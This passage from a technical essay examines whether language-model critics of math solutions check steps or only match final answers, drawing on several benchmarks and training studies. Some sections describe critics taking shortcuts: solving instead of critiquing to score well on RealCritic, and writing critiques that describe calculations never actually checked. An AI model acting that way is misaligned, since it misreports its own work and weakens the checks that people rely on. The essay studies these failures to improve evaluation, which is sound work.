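A critic that can't see a solution's final answer may still work out the right one, but it can't do this reliably on problems that are too hard for it. Such problems therefore help to separate answer matching from step checking without any editing of the solutions. A critic that matches answers has no trustworthy answer to compare with, while one that checks steps can still reject a false identity or a wrong sum, even in a solution it couldn't have written.

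### Grouping problems by solve rate

The tester first has the critic answer each problem many times in a fresh session, without a solution in view, since seeing one could lead the critic toward or away from the right answer. The share of right answers is the critic's solve rate s on that problem. With 64 attempts, the margin of error is at most about 12 percentage points. Eight attempts are only enough to group problems roughly by solve rate.

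The tester then groups the problems by solve rate and, in new sessions, shows the critic right and wrong solutions by other models. For each group, the tester reports the share of right solutions and the share of wrong solutions that the critic accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. A critic that accepts every solution has a balanced accuracy of 50% in every group.

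We can calculate what a critic would score if it only matched answers. It accepts a right solution when its own answer is right, which happens with probability s. It accepts a wrong solution when its own answer is also wrong and happens to be the same wrong answer. If c is the chance that two wrong answers agree, it accepts wrong solutions at the rate (1 − s)c. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

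½[1 + s − (1 − s)c].

The table shows the results for c = 0.1.

| Solve rate s | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 1% | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 8% | 56% |
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 45% |

The critic loses accuracy almost entirely by rejecting right solutions. As the solve rate s falls from 0.9 to 0.2, its acceptance rate falls by 70 percentage points for right solutions and rises by only 7 for wrong ones. On hard problems it rejects almost everything, which is the opposite of accepting by default. Once s drops below c/(1 + c), about 9% here, the critic accepts wrong solutions more often than right ones, so its balanced accuracy is below 50%.

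### Why a fall in accuracy proves little

A critic whose accuracy stays level as its solve rate falls can't be relying on answer matching. But a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a critic is relying on it, because harder problems also have harder steps. A model that hasn't learned a theorem may fail to solve a problem that needs it, and may also accept a solution that applies the theorem where its conditions don't hold. Its accuracy as a critic would then fall even if it checked every step.

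If the tester sorts solutions by their final answers, a critic that checks steps can also produce the more specific pattern in the table, where the loss is mostly on right solutions. Right answers reached through flawed steps are far more common on hard problems, so on ProcessBench a perfect step checker would accept 96.5% of the right answers on GSM8K but only 48.2% on Omni-MATH, and would reject every wrong answer on both. Its balanced accuracy against outcome labels would fall from 98% on GSM8K to 74% on Omni-MATH. The tester therefore needs right solutions whose steps people have checked.

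To control for harder steps, the tester can plant the same small error, such as 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8, in correct solutions to easy and hard problems. The critic gets credit only if it accepts the original and names the planted step in the altered version. A step checker should do about equally well on easy and hard problems if it can follow the rest of the hard solutions. An answer matcher would fail on most of the hard problems because it would reject the original solutions too.

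### Fifteen models as solvers and critics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used GPT-4o and 14 open models as both solvers and critics. The open models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems (from grade-school to competition level), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, then judged solutions by all 15 models, usually four right and four wrong from each solver. The researchers classed a solution as right or wrong by its final answer alone.

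The team grouped problems by the average solve rate of all fifteen models, so a particular critic may easily solve a problem in the hardest group. Using each model's 64 attempts to regroup the problems by each critic's own solve rate would test answer matching more directly.

#### Problem difficulty

Critics accepted more correct solutions as the problems got easier, in every model family and all three subject areas, but they showed no clear trend in rejecting wrong ones. A critic that matches answers would produce roughly this pattern, and so would one that checks steps if the labels record only the final answer. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each verdict also got better at rejecting wrong solutions as the problems got easier.

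In one example, GPT-4o clearly relied on its own answer. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of five different colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the color that Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o accepted that there were six outcomes and two favorable ones, which gives 1/3, but rejected the solution because its own answer was 1/5.

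Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 of GPT-4o's judgements of correct solutions at each level of difficulty. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to look for critiques in which GPT-4o had worked out its own solution and made a mistake. It found such a mistake in 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem. They conclude that the critic's own faulty solutions are a major cause of these rejections.

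That figure probably overstates answer matching, because GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to count partial and implicit solutions, including any claim about what the correct reasoning would be. A critic that checked a single step and "corrected" it wrongly would count as having solved the problem incorrectly, even if it never compared final answers. The other 60.9% of wrongful rejections need a different explanation. Some may be justified objections to a flawed step in a solution with a right answer.

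#### Strength of the solver

Wrong solutions were much harder to detect when a strong model had written them. As a math critic, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B on the same problems. Its solve rate was therefore the same in both cases. If it had judged solutions only by comparing their final answers with its own, accepting 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions would have required it to get at least 83% of the problems wrong and to give the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B on at least 83% of those. This is unlikely, so the critic probably accepted many solutions without solving the problems.

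The team attributes the difference to the kind of errors solvers make. Weaker models more often contradict themselves, make basic slips or never give an answer. In one problem, Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the solver must find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2, with probability 1/36, or both choose odd primes, with probability 25/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added the probability of an odd sum and got 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and gave the right answer.

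GPT-4o's solution to the same problem omitted the case where both players choose 2, but made no other mistake, and reached 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd. Its other critique shows that it could solve this problem, so answer matching would have led it to reject the solution. It seems instead to have accepted the argument because it was fluent. The same critic may therefore solve the problem when a solution looks suspicious and accept the solution by default otherwise.

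#### Strength of the critic

Across all problems, critics that solved more also judged more accurately. The relation was nearly linear overall but weaker within some difficulty levels. The next table compares approximate results for mathematics with the balanced accuracy that answer matching would give with c = 0.1.

| Average solve rate of all models | Critic | Critic's solve rate | Critic's balanced accuracy | Predicted by answer matching |
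|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% | 67% |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| 40–50% | Another model | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% | 89% |

The weaker solvers come close to the prediction, but Qwen3-32B falls well short of it. An answer matcher's balanced accuracy would equal its solve rate even if all wrong answers agreed (c = 1), which is the worst case. If Qwen3-32B were only matching answers, it should therefore have scored at least about 80% on the problems in the last row. The easiest problems give a similar result. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their accuracy as critics differed by about ten points.

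These critics would have done better if they had solved each problem as accurately as they do when asked only to solve it, and then compared answers. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap between solving and judging when models chose the better of two responses. Depending on the model, they chose wrongly on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose wrongly on 33.7% of such problems, while guessing would have been wrong on 50%.

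This doesn't rule out answer matching, because Sun and colleagues also found that models solve problems less well while they are judging. A critic that solves a problem 80% of the time in a fresh session might reach the right answer only 60% of the time while judging someone else's solution. Testers should also record any final answer that the critic gives in its critique. If its verdicts depend on whether the solution matches that answer, even when that answer is wrong, the critic is probably matching answers. If the critique contains no answer, testers can't make this check, but they can still use the fresh solve rate to choose which problems to examine.

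#### Telling the critic to solve first

Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt in which they told the critic to solve the problem, state its answer and refer to its own solution when judging. In another prompt, they told it to grade the given solution step by step. With Qwen2.5-72B as the critic, both prompts produced the same trends in mathematics as the original. Right solutions were easier to recognise on easier problems, and wrong solutions were harder to detect when they came from stronger solvers. The trends alone therefore don't show whether a critic matches answers or checks steps.

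The solve-first prompt could be more useful for comparing verdicts on individual solutions. If a critic's ordinary verdicts matched its solve-first verdicts even where those were wrong, and differed from its step-by-step verdicts on the same solutions, the critic would probably be matching answers.

On hard reasoning questions in ordinary language, the critics' balanced accuracy fell below 50%. The team suggests that they were matching answers on questions with only three or four options. A critic that does this and never solves a three-option question would reject every right solution. If it picked between the two wrong options at random, it would also accept half of the wrong solutions, giving it a balanced accuracy of 25%. (The paper attributes the correct rejections to cases where solver and critic choose the same wrong answer, but the critic rejects a solution only when their answers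 differ.) Mathematics has many more possible wrong answers, so c is usually lower and the effect rarely appears.

A score below 50% rules out random guessing and accepting every solution by default. It doesn't prove that the critic is matching answers, because on such questions the right answers may come with poor reasoning and the wrong ones with a plausible argument. A critic that judged only how convincing each solution seemed would then get many verdicts wrong.

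### Solutions that share the critic's wrong answer

A more direct test uses problems to which the critic keeps giving the same wrong answer. On these problems, an answer matcher should accept solutions that end in that answer and reject correct ones. Suppose a critic always answers 25/36 to the problem about primes because it forgets that both players can choose 2. The tester could show it four solutions in separate sessions. The table gives the expected verdicts.

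| Solution | Final answer | Answer matching | Step checking | Default acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both cases and adds them correctly | 13/18 | Accepts only if its answer changes, so usually rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Forgets that both can choose 2 | 25/36 | Accepts | Rejects if it notices the missing case | Accepts |
| Counts both cases but adds 1/36 + 25/36 as 25/36 | 25/36 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
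| Counts both cases but adds 1/36 + 25/36 as 27/36 | 3/4 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The solution that forgets a case is a weak test on its own, because a critic that checks every step might overlook the same case. The last two solutions avoid this problem because they differ only in the result of one wrong addition, and anyone who checks that addition can reject both. If a critic accepts many more of the solutions whose error leads to its own answer than of the others, it is very likely comparing answers. The tester should vary the size of the errors so that those leading to the critic's answer are no harder to spot than the rest.

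With natural solutions, the tester also has to allow for errors that would fool anyone. The tester can give the same solutions to other critics that don't share the wrong answer, and check whether the critic that does share it is more lenient than they are.

Jin and colleagues used a similar control to show that models judging medical images favor their own wrong answers. Each model judged the same set of wrong answers without knowing which model had written them, and the adjusted odds of accepting an answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The result shows that models repeat their own mistakes, but because the answers had no worked steps, it doesn't show that models would overlook a bad step to do so.

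Lu and colleagues found, in mathematics and other subjects, that a critic helps less when its own solutions resemble the solver's. They measured the benefit by how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the solver's solutions overall. A critic that only compared the solver's answers with its own would produce this result. Suppose that the solver and the critic each solve half of the problems, independently of each other. If their answers match in 10% of the cases where both are wrong, 91% of the accepted solutions are right. If they match in 80% of those cases, only 56% are right, slightly more than the 50% from accepting everything.

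But step checking could produce it too. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of solutions by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked its work, the errors that remain are ones it failed to see, and a second check by the same model, however thorough, will probably miss many of them. The pair of solutions with different slips would distinguish step checking from answer matching, because the critic would have had no earlier chance to overlook either slip.

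### Verifying more steps than a model gets right

Pandit and colleagues also used Hard2Verify to compare solving with checking. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The team takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, and suggests that critics may not need to be as strong as the best solvers.

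The solver's share of correct steps is a low bar for the critic's score. A critic that accepts every step reaches it without checking anything, because it agrees with the human labels on exactly the correct steps. If a share g of the steps are correct, and the critic accepts a share t of those and catches a share u of the wrong ones, it judges gt + (1 − g)u of all steps correctly. This exceeds g whenever the wrong steps it catches outnumber the correct steps it rejects.

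Llama-3.3-70B accepts nearly every step, yet it judged about 61.4% of steps correctly on the whole benchmark. A critic that accepts everything would score 58.1%, the share of steps that are correct. Llama-3.3-70B wasn't judging its own solutions, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that does.

Hard2Verify's strict grading, which marks a step wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, widens the gap between the solver's score and the critic's. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 3 and every later step depends on that mistake, the solver scores 20%. A critic that finds that one mistake and rejects the later steps scores 100%, and a critic that rejects all ten steps without reading them scores 80%.

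A low share of correct steps also doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem. Each model wrote only one solution per problem and might do better on another attempt. A critic could then find the mistake by comparing the old solution with the new one. Since most of the problems ask for proofs, the critic would have to compare intermediate results.

Another result from the same benchmark is better evidence of checking without solving. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions, or about 6%, were correct throughout. As a critic of all three models' solutions, it located 25.9% of the first errors and passed 81.0% of the correct solutions. If Claude could find errors only in problems it could solve, we'd expect it to locate far fewer. Some of the 25.9% will be lucky guesses, since errors tend to come after the first few steps. Errors in Claude's own solutions were also the easiest for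 all three critics to catch. Having Claude attempt each problem several times would show how many of the errors it located were in problems it never solved.

Evidence from a different set of critics supports the same conclusion. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B came close to frontier models at judging difficult proofs when the researchers combined several prompts. Frontier models are much better at solving such problems, so judging seems to depend less on solving ability. But the comparison is of overall performance, and a smaller model could still do badly on the problems it can't solve.

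When a critic misses errors in its own solutions, comparing it with a second critic on the same solutions can show whether the errors are hard for other models too. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's, as we'd expect from a critic that repeats its mistakes. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so at least part of Gemini's difficulty must come from errors that were hard for both models to catch.

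### When solving is a fair way to check

Any careful check involves some solving. A critic has to subtract to confirm that 568° − 360° = 208°, and it has to count the ordered pairs of odd primes in the earlier problem to confirm that there are 25. Both calculations start from something already in the solution and test whether the next statement follows. A critic that does this for every step is checking the steps, even if its critique contains most of a solution. The analysis of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections didn't separate this kind of calculation from solving the whole problem.

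Solving the whole problem can also provide good evidence about the answer. Suppose that half of the solutions are right and that c, the chance that two wrong answers match, is 0.1. With a solve rate of 0.9, 99% of the solutions that an answer matcher accepts are right, and 91% of those it rejects are wrong. With a solve rate of 0.2, 71% of its acceptances are correct, because two solvers rarely reach the same wrong answer, but only 53% of its rejections are correct, which is barely better than guessing. On hard problems, a user could reasonably take agreement as encouraging but should ignore disagreement.

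Sun and colleagues consider it a defect when a judge fails to use an answer that it could have worked out. All of their judges reached roughly 95% accuracy when given the right answer. Their training method therefore requires the judge to solve the problem first. On problems with a definite answer, half of the reward is for the judge's own answer and half is for its choice between the two responses. This makes sense if the judge's job is to pick responses with right answers, but it doesn't reward the judge for noticing the bad cancellation in Solution B.

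A tester can separate the two uses of solving by asking about a valid step that comes after an error. Solution C, for example, correctly reduces 2/8 to 1/4 after its wrong addition. If the tester asks only whether the reduction follows from the previous line, a critic that recalculates from that line will accept it, while a critic that compares the result with its own answer of 1/2 will reject it. The same question works on problems that the critic can't solve, as long as it can do the step in question.

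## Whether the critique names the real mistake

The tests so far have used only a critic's verdict or the number of the step it flags. A text critic also gives its reasons, and these can be wrong even when the verdict and the step are right. Solution C, for example, adds the numerators and denominators separately to get 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8. Four critics might all reject it at step 2, with these explanations.

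| What the critique says about step 2 | Does it name the real mistake? | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The solution adds the denominators. The sum is 2/4, or 1/2. | Yes | Right |
| The fractions need a common denominator first. That gives 4/16 + 4/16 = 8/16, or 1/2. | No, they already have one | Right |
| The solution should multiply the denominators. The sum is 2/16, or 1/8. | No | Wrong |
| The solution adds the denominators. The sum is 2/4, or 1/3. | Yes | Wrong |

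Scoring only the verdict and the step number gives all four critiques full marks. To tell them apart, a tester can check either the explanation or the corrected answer. The two checks give different results for the critique that asks for a common denominator and the one that reduces 2/4 to 1/3.

### Right step, wrong explanation

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found cases on ProcessBench where a critic flagged the same step as the human annotators but misidentified the mistake. In a problem about handshakes, it correctly flagged step 2 but misunderstood the graph theory, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In a geometry problem, it gave contradictory feedback and missed the actual mistake, a misuse of the Pythagorean theorem. In a problem about the sum of a geometric series, it misread the error and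 ended with another wrong answer, 2047/2048.

The team therefore made the ProcessBench score stricter by giving a critic credit for a flawed solution only if its correction also reaches a right answer. They also relaxed the score by accepting a step number one away from the label, because neighbouring steps often both contribute to the error. In one solution, for example, a step states a false pattern in some remainders and the next step applies it. This tolerance helps critics that guess, since it raises the chance that a random step counts as right in a nine-step solution from 11% to about 31%.

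The team doesn't report how the same critiques score under the old and new rules. For a rough comparison, the next table uses ordinary location scores from two other studies. The Qwen2.5-72B scores come from *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and the o1-mini scores are the original ProcessBench results. All figures are F1 scores.

| Subset | Qwen2.5-72B, location only | Qwen2.5-72B, correction also required | o1-mini, location only | o1-mini, correction also required |
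|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 68.9 | 93.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH | 61.0 | 50.9 | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.9 | 25.5 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8 | 20.0 | 82.4 | 38.6 |
| Average | 59.7 | 41.3 | 87.9 | 65.2 |

Both models lose about 5 to 10 points on the two easier subsets and 25 to 44 points on the harder ones. The prompts differ between studies, so some of the change may be unrelated to the scoring. But scores fell even though the one-step tolerance should raise them, so the correction requirement probably lowers them a lot.

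Some of the loss may come from critics that understand the error but can't solve the problem. To meet the requirement, a critic has to finish the problem after explaining the error, and on Olympiad problems it often can't. In another study by the same team, Qwen2.5-72B solved 44.2% of a sample from OlympiadBench and o1-mini solved 49.4%, so a critic that explained every error perfectly could still lose about half its credit there.

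The team also trained its own critic, SCRIT. They had Qwen2.5-72B write critiques with a reference solution in view, then trained the same model to produce such critiques without the reference. This raised its average on the four subsets from 41.3 to 50.1. Some of the training critiques showed answer matching. They approved every intermediate step, then declared the last one wrong because its answer differed from the reference.

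To remove such critiques, Tang and colleagues had the model check each correction and discarded the critique if the model found a fault. About half of the 665,000 solutions yielded a critique that passed. In a smaller trial with 10,000 training examples, leaving out this filter lowered the stricter score from 40.2 to 37.2, but the accuracy of the corrections alone fell only from 56.8% to 56.0%. These differences are small and come from one trial, but they suggest that a critic can get worse at locating errors while its corrections stay about as accurate.

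### Scoring a critique by its correction

The same team had earlier built *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that ignores the step number and scores only the correction. They argue that a good critique should lead to a better solution. The critic receives a problem and a solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer.

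The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to problems from five mathematics datasets and three multiple-choice datasets. About half the solutions have the right answer. The prompt tells the critic to check the steps in order, stop at the first error and explain it. The critic then has to keep the steps before the error and rewrite the rest.

A strong solver can do well on this test without using its critique. It can write any plausible objection, solve the problem from scratch and present the result as a correction. If it solves 90% of the problems, it scores 90%. A critic that explains every error correctly but can finish only 30% of the solutions would score 30% on the flawed ones.

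The published results allow a comparison with this shortcut, because the team also had each model solve the same problems directly. The table makes this comparison for Qwen2.5-72B and adds the score from approving every solution unchanged.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B's score as a critic | Score from ignoring the solution and solving the problem | Score from approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.6 | 96.7 | 49.8 |
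| MATH | 71.6 | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| College Math | 51.3 | 46.2 | 49.8 |
| Minerva Math | 47.1 | 37.9 | 49.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.1 | 44.2 | 49.8 |

On four of the five datasets, one of these two shortcuts would have beaten the real score, and on College Math, approving everything would have come within two points of it. Qwen2.5-72B evidently wasn't just solving each problem from scratch, or it would have done better on GSM8K and MATH. But we couldn't tell from a high score on this benchmark whether a critic had found the mistakes.

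A critic can also get full credit for approving a solution with bad steps if the final answer is right. Tang and colleagues deliberately took solutions with right answers from weaker models where they could, because those models' solutions often contain bad steps even when the answer is right. One question asks how many digits follow the decimal point when 1/2¹⁰ is written as a decimal. A small Qwen model proposed to multiply "the base by the number of digits in the base", which makes no sense, and then gave the right answer, 10. A critic that approves this solution and repeats the 10 gets full credit, although the solution would expose a critic that trusts the answer if the benchmark scored its judgment of the steps.

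A correction can score better for reasons unrelated to mathematics. The team reports that o1-mini was the only model whose answers improved on average when it critiqued its own solutions. Much of the gain comes from College Math, where its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 44.1%. The other five models scored between 40.1% and 46.2% on their first attempt, so o1-mini could probably solve more than a fifth of these problems. It may have given many right answers in a form the grading program didn't recognise, then restated them properly in the correction.

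#### The check for solving first

The team knew that a model might solve the problem instead of critiquing the solution, so they wrote a prompt for another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to detect two kinds of cheating. In one, the critic solves the problem before critiquing the solution. In the other, it points out an error but then bypasses it by writing its own solution. Experts found that 98 of the 100 critiques they reviewed followed the rules, so the team left the check out of the standard procedure.

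This is weak evidence that the corrections depended on the critiques. The main prompt already includes an instruction to write the critique first, so we'd expect it to come before the correction in nearly every case. A reasoning model such as o1-mini can also solve the problem in its private reasoning before it writes the critique. The check can't detect this because it covers only the finished text.

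A better control would have a different model write the correction. The tester could choose a solver that has repeatedly failed the problem and measure how often it succeeds with the critique, with a critique of a different flawed solution to the same problem, and with no critique. Only the success rate above those of the other two conditions would count in the critic's favour. The tester would first have to delete the final answer and any worked steps leading to it from both critiques, or the solver could copy them. *RefCritic* uses a similar measure as a training reward.

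### Scoring the explanation itself

A test that is simpler in principle is to check whether the critique names the real mistake. In RealCritic, graduate students in science and engineering did this for critiques that Qwen2.5-72B wrote about solutions to MATH problems, comparing each critique with the solution and a reference solution. The critique's verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 32% of those right verdicts (26.0% of all cases) came with a poor analysis.

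That third combines two faults. The critic either missed the true error in a flawed solution or claimed an error in a correct one, contradicting its own verdict. The paper doesn't report these separately, so the share of rightly rejected solutions with a wrong explanation could be higher or lower than 32%. The sample also appears small. The percentages fit 123 critiques, of which 100 had the right verdict, so the margin of error is about nine points.

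The figures for wrong verdicts are much less useful. If a critic approved a flawed solution, the students rated its analysis as poor only if it mentioned an error, which contradicted the approval, so a critique that mentioned no error counted as high quality.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check for seven language models acting as judges. Each judge saw a question with a correct answer and a flawed one, explained in two to four sentences which was better, and gave its verdict. GPT-4o had planted one known error in each flawed answer, such as an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstated claim or a missing essential condition.

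When a judge's verdict was right, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the judge's explanation with the planted error. An explanation passed only if it named that error. Calling one answer "more accurate" or naming a different fault was not enough. Of the 700 explanations, 100 from each judge, 622 (88.9%) passed.

A human annotator then reviewed all 78 failures and 42 of the passes. The annotator agreed with all 42 passes but overturned 10 of the failures, which would raise the number of passes to 632, or 90.3%. The annotator could see Claude's decisions and may have been inclined to agree with them. With only 42 passes reviewed, a few percent of the others could be wrong.

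On a harder set of questions, each of which at least one judge had got wrong, the share of correct verdicts with a passing explanation ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are too imprecise to rank the models, since some appear to come from fewer than ten explanations and the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%.

The share also has to be read alongside accuracy, because it leaves out every wrong verdict. GPT-4o-mini named the planted error in 75.0% of the explanations tested on the harder set, but it chose the right answer so rarely that Li and colleagues, multiplying the two rates, estimate it did both on only 20.3% of the questions. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 76.9%. Testers of math critics could report the same product, which would be the share of all flawed solutions in which the critic both finds the error and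 explains it correctly.

The figure of about 89% probably overstates how well math critics explain errors. Only 356 of the 2,092 questions were mathematical, and those came from GSM8K. The judges also saw a correct answer next to the flawed one, so they could find the error by comparing the two. A critic usually sees only one solution. Planted errors may also be easier to describe. When the SCRIT team had a model insert errors into solutions, most were simple arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables.

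Automatic scoring of explanations is less reliable for errors of omission. Claude's decisions matched the annotator's on all 17 explanations about invented facts but on only 36 of 42 about missing conditions. Gaps in a proof are likely to pose the same difficulty, since they are also omissions.

### Verdicts that form before the explanation

A critique can describe a check that never took place. Zhou and colleagues found examples among Qwen3-8B's mistakes on ProcessBench. One solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The critique included the line x + 69 − 25 = x + 44 and reported no error. That line repeats the solution's false sum, −16 + 100 = 69, even though it looks like a calculation. Another critique copied a faulty algebraic expansion in the same way.

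The critic could reject correct work for equally superficial reasons. One solution correctly found the area of a rectangle measuring 4 by 5 yards, but the critic objected that the diagram didn't make clear which side was which. In another case, the critic judged a result correct but rejected the step because it used a rounded decimal.

The team suspected that the critic had settled on a verdict before writing these passages, and looked for it in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. They concentrated on the line break just before the critic discusses a given step. They had the critic judge each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions whose error it sometimes caught and sometimes missed. They then averaged the hidden states before successful rejections, averaged those before false acceptances, and subtracted,

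d = h̄(rejected) − h̄(accepted).

To test whether this difference affects verdicts, they added a multiple of d to the hidden state h at every line break while the critic was writing, and rescaled the result to its original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖.

Here α sets how strongly the vector is applied. A second vector, computed the same way from correct solutions, is meant to make the critic more lenient.

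On the MATH subset, the critic accepted up to 33.3% fewer flawed solutions with the strict vector and rejected up to 56.5% fewer correct solutions with the lenient vector. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of the model's 36. Changing the hidden state before a passage can therefore change the verdict in that passage.

The explanations changed too. With the strict vector, the critic worked out that −16 + 100 is 84 and gave the right result, x + 59. The vector may change the verdict directly, and the critic then writes a justification for it. Or the vector may make the critic more likely to recalculate, in which case the verdict depends on the written calculation.

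The verdict can't be wholly fixed by the time the critic has read the solution, because the same critic, given the same input, accepted some solutions on some attempts and rejected them on others. Zhou and colleagues built the strict vector from these solutions. The critic's hidden states still contain useful information before it writes any critique, and the team trained a small classifier to predict from them whether a solution was correct. They used its predictions to decide which vector to apply, and applied it only where the hidden state didn't already point in that vector's direction. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3.

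An early verdict isn't necessarily a shortcut either. A text critic might check a sum while reading it, as a PRM must. The critique, written afterward, might or might not describe that check accurately.

A tester could check whether the critic's written analysis affects its verdict by stopping the critic just before it discusses the labelled step and asking for an immediate verdict on that step. If this verdict nearly always matches the one the critic gives after writing its analysis, the writing adds little. The tester could also change a number in the critic's own calculation, let it continue, and see whether the verdict changes to match.

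Some critics can check more when told to. On MATH, Qwen3-8B located 58.4% of the errors with the standard ProcessBench prompt and 66.8% with a prompt that told it to be as critical as possible and to verify, recalculate or reflect on each step. It also passed slightly more of the correct solutions with the second prompt. That prompt changed several things at once, so we can't say how much of the gain came from recalculating.

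### Why rejections reveal more than approvals

A critique of a flawed solution can include proof that the solution is wrong. If a critic rejects Solution B because the same cancellation fails for 16/68, anyone can confirm that the objection is sound, whether the critic reached its verdict before or after writing the objection.

A wrong reason for a correct rejection is harder to interpret. An answer matcher may invent a fault because a wrong final answer implies that some step is wrong. But a critic that checks the steps may also detect an invalid step and explain it badly, as human graders sometimes do. Either kind of critic could have written the handshake critique.

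An approval is the weakest evidence that a critic checked a step. A critic could write "Step 1 correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4" because it did the division, copied the line or approves everything. Even a written calculation is weak evidence, as in the x + 69 − 25 example.

The tester can learn more by changing the solution. In the bandage problem, the tester could replace x + 44 with x + 59 in one version and x + 52 in another, adjust the intermediate sums to match, and ask for a critique of each. A critic that recalculates should write −16 + 100 = 84 every time and approve only x + 59. One that copies from the solution will write a different sum for each version and approve them all.

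## Results for critics trained on answer-correctness labels

Showing whether answer-correctness labels teach a critic to check steps or take a shortcut requires comparing the same model before and after training. Several teams published such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, and in all of them the critics gave more accurate verdicts after training. This is expected, because the training rewards correct verdicts. It is less clear whether the critics also got better at finding the wrong step.

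### Better verdicts without much better critiques

The first stage of RefCritic shows that training can make a critic's verdicts more accurate without making its critiques much more useful to a solver. Tang and colleagues collected about 10,000 critiques from a 32B reasoning model, kept only those whose verdict matched the outcome label, and trained two 14B models to imitate them. They then tested the critics on solutions to the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition. The verdict accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but when the solver used its critiques to revise rejected solutions, the solver's final accuracy was 15.0%, compared with 14.5% before the critic was trained. For the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, while the solver's accuracy after revision fell slightly, from 52.1% to 51.4%. The team found that correct verdicts often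 followed shallow or faulty reasoning, and that many critiques located the error but gave no usable advice.

The jump to 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks. The solver got only 14.4% of these problems right, so if the test solutions had the same share of correct answers, a critic that rejected every solution would have scored about 86%.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap with reinforcement learning. In the first stage of training, the critic earns 1 if its verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 1 if the solver's revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict matches the label. The critic is prompted to judge each step, but neither reward depends on those judgements. The table gives the results on MATH for a critic and solver both built on Qwen2.5-3B.

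| Training so far | Verdict accuracy | Solver's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | | 36.9% |
| Imitation of example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Reward for verdicts | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Reward for verdicts and revisions | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The verdict reward raised verdict accuracy by 12 points but raised the solver's score by less than 2. A second round of both stages brought verdict accuracy to 86.5% and the solver's score to 51.0%.

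Always rejecting would give about 63% accuracy here, so the trained critic did much more than repeat one verdict. But answer matching could explain its 82.8% accuracy. Suppose the critic and the solver each answer correctly 95% of the time on the same 30% of the problems and 12% of the time on the rest. This gives the solver's actual average. If two wrong answers match one time in ten, a critic that only compared answers would give the right verdict on 86% of the solutions. Xi and colleagues' main experiments measure verdicts and revisions, and neither measure can distinguish such a critic from one that checks the steps.

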